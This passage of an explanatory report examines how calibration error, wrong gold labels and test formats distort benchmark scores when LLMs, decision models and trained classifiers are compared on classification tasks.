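$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here *n* with subscript *b* is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 80% of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 60% of those are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

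| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 80.9% | 0.116 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 80.4% | 0.078 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 79.5% | 0.101 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 73.8% | 0.170 |
| SII-Decision-27B (decision model) | No | 79.2% | 0.015 |
| Jev (decision model) | No | 78.4% | 0.053 |
| Kev-0.8B (decision model) | No | 49.6% | 0.043 |

Duan and colleagues built SII-Decision-27B themselves, by training Qwen3.8-27B to immediately give the answers it would otherwise reach by reasoning. They ran the GPT-6 models without reasoning, and the LLMs they ran with reasoning were not the strongest available, so the table does not show how close decision models come to the best reasoning LLMs. The decision models did best when the evidence was in the text. In medicine, finance and law, the best of them trailed the best LLM by three to six points.

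Reasoning can help much more on questions that take several steps. When Li and Wagle let the small model Qwen3.5-4B write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before choosing an answer, its accuracy on JevBench rose from 81.4% to 94.8%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.4%. A low score for a model that must answer immediately can therefore reflect the missing reasoning more than a lack of ability.

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. Kev-0.8B was right only half the time, but its ECE was low because its confidence was similarly low. The LLMs' higher ECEs also partly reflect how the researchers obtained the probabilities. Duan and colleagues had the LLMs write out their probabilities, while Deußer and colleagues read Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for the options directly. Qwen3.8-27B's average ECE over 33 datasets was 0.075, almost the same as Jev's 0.074.

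Even Jev's probabilities are reliable only for some questions. When Duan and colleagues gave it the number of items of each of four kinds and asked which kind a hidden item was, it always picked the most common kind but gave it an average probability of 89%, when the true figure was 36%. Most benchmark questions have one definite answer, so a model that knows the answer should be nearly certain, and such tests hardly penalise this overconfidence.

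Jev's confidence is still useful for deciding which answers to check. Its accuracy on BANKING77 was 79.7% overall but 96.3% on the half of the messages where it was most confident. This applies when the list of labels includes the correct one. When contact-centre messages matched no listed intent, most of the decision models Laskar and colleagues tested recognised this in only 6% to 27% of cases.

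### Wrong gold labels

A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 messages and two possible labels, and 100 of the gold labels are wrong. A model that gets every message right scores only 90%. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

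The second term is the share of cases where the model and the annotator make the same mistake. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. With more than two labels, the second term is usually smaller, because the model and the annotator can choose different wrong labels.

Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking if a trained classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes. For example, a classifier might get 810 of the 900 correctly labelled messages right and repeat the annotators' mistake on 60 of the other 100. It would score 870 despite giving the true label for only 850 messages, and would rank above the more accurate model, which gave the true label for 950 but scored 860.

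In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues found both effects in real data. They used four datasets in which the task is to judge whether one text is consistent with another. In one example, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original annotators had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it.

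The researchers had four LLMs label 640 examples and combined their predictions. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, then relabelled the examples where the combined prediction differed from the original label, without seeing either. They concluded that 13% of the original labels were wrong overall, ranging from 6% to 21% depending on the dataset.

The next table compares scores before and after the correction. It ranks nine models by AUC, which measures how well a model's probabilities separate the two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

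| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% → 83% | 0.81 → 0.93 | 3 → 1 |
| PaLM 2 | 71% → 81% | 0.81 → 0.91 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o | 74% → 83% | 0.81 → 0.91 | 4 → 4 |
| DeBERTa, first trained on a similar task | 87% → 87% | 0.93 → 0.91 | 1 → 2 |
| DeBERTa | 76% → 73% | 0.84 → 0.80 | 2 → 8 |

Both DeBERTa classifiers were trained on other examples from the same datasets, and the experts had not checked the labels on those examples. The plain version fell from second place to eighth, as one would expect if it had picked up some of the annotators' errors. But the other version still had the highest accuracy, four points above GPT-4. The claim that GPT-4 overtook it is true only for AUC.

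The method probably exaggerates the LLMs' gains. The experts checked only examples where the LLMs' combined prediction disagreed with the original label, so corrections could raise that prediction's score but never lower it. Mistakes that the LLMs shared with the annotators stayed in the "corrected" data. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 benefited most directly because they were among the four LLMs whose predictions were combined. The wrong labels the experts found are still good evidence that the original scores were too low.

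Ying and Thomas flagged 14% of the labels in BANKING77's training data. If the same share of test labels were wrong at random, even a perfect model would score only 86%. Trained classifiers score higher, so the test errors must be rarer or follow a pattern that the classifiers have learned.

### The same images in different tests

Kisel and colleagues examined labels and test formats together, using models that accept images as well as text. They showed the models images from ImageNet, listed all 1,000 of its classes, and asked for one. LLaVA-OneVision gave an answer that wasn't on the list for 26.8% of images, and GPT-4o did so for 5.3%.

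Earlier studies had marked such replies wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text-comparison model to convert each one to the class name closest in meaning. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7% and GPT-4o's from 75.4% to 76.4%. LLaVA-OneVision reached 62.0% when it described the image freely, without seeing a list, and its description was then matched to a class. GPT-4o scored lower that way, at 70.9%, so neither format gives higher accuracy for every model.

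Converting answers outside the list to the nearest listed class also hides cases where such an answer may have been reasonable. People who relabelled the images found that about 4% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. GPT-4o named something outside the list for 16.4% of these, compared with 3.4% of the images that had one undisputed label. A photograph of a seagull, for example, has no correct class, but the conversion changes the answer "seagull" to the nearest listed bird.

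Multiple-choice questions made the same task look much easier. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the wrong options were three random classes, 90.7% when they were classes that a trained image model often confused with the right one, and 74.7% when they were all 999 other classes. The images and original labels stayed the same, so the 25-point range comes from the choice of wrong options and the change in prompt.

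Kisel and colleagues also had people relabel 31,250 images, allowing several correct labels where an image showed several objects. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, an image model trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at 90%, so the gap between them fell from 13.7 to 7.7 points. The new scores count any answer as correct for images that fit no class, but leaving those images out changes the gap only slightly, to 8.0 points.

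On 1,894 images that showed one object and had the wrong original label, GPT-4o was right 38.3% of the time and EVA-02 26.8%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's mistakes, like the classifier in the worked example. EVA-02 still did better overall, so wrong labels explain only part of the gap between the two models.

### Formats that raise or lower a score

Scores can fall when a model has to report the same classification in an unusual way. In *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) gave seven LLMs numbered lists of texts from six benchmarks. Average accuracy was only slightly lower when the models labelled a whole list at once (72.3%) than when they labelled one text at a time (75.5%). The models also had to give the numbers of the texts that belonged under each label, such as all the news items about sport. Compared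 with labelling the whole list, accuracy on this task was 12.1 points lower when one reply covered all the labels and 32.0 points lower when each label had its own prompt.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B gave nearly perfect lists when Wang and colleagues replaced each text with its gold label, so the models could handle the numbers themselves. The researchers conclude that LLMs cannot properly combine selecting numbers with classifying and lack "true understanding" of the problem.

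Stricter scoring is a simpler explanation for part of the larger drop. With a separate prompt for each label, a text counted as correct only if the model listed its number under the right label and no other. With four news topics, the model had to make four correct decisions about each text. If each decision were right 92% of the time, independently, all four would be right only 72% of the time. The models also could not compare the labels, so they had to make absolute judgements, which are harder for LLMs. GPT-4's score fell less than the average. With ten texts, it scored 81.9% when it labelled them, 78.8% when it listed numbers for all labels together and 66.3% when it did so label by label. All seven models are old, and the researchers did not test people.

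Even the layout of the prompt can change a model's score. Iqbal and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B scored 63.5 on financial news with a prompt designed for another model, but 73.1 with ordinary lettered options. A model trained from Qwen3.5-4B to make decisions had seemed 10 points better, but this advantage disappeared once Qwen3.5-4B had a suitable prompt.

The rule that turns probabilities into labels can have a larger effect. Deußer and colleagues asked Jev whether clauses in terms of service were unfair in any of eight ways. Counting every probability above 0.5 as a "yes" gave an F1 score of 0.50. With a separate threshold for each question, chosen on 1,000 other labelled examples, the score rose to 0.75. The probabilities were the same, so the first score understated how well Jev could separate unfair clauses from the rest.

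Other features of a test raise scores, such as options that reveal the answer without the question. Jev may also have seen MMLU in training. It got 94.3% of the questions that require calculation right, compared with 91.3% of the rest, although its maker lists arithmetic as a weakness. Two open models scored lower on the calculation questions, as one would expect. Changing the order of the options did not affect Jev's score, so it had not simply memorised the letters of the correct options, but it could have memorised the answers themselves.

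Test format can therefore raise or lower a score, by 10 points or more in several of these experiments. Many of the reported margins between LLMs and trained classifiers are no larger than that.
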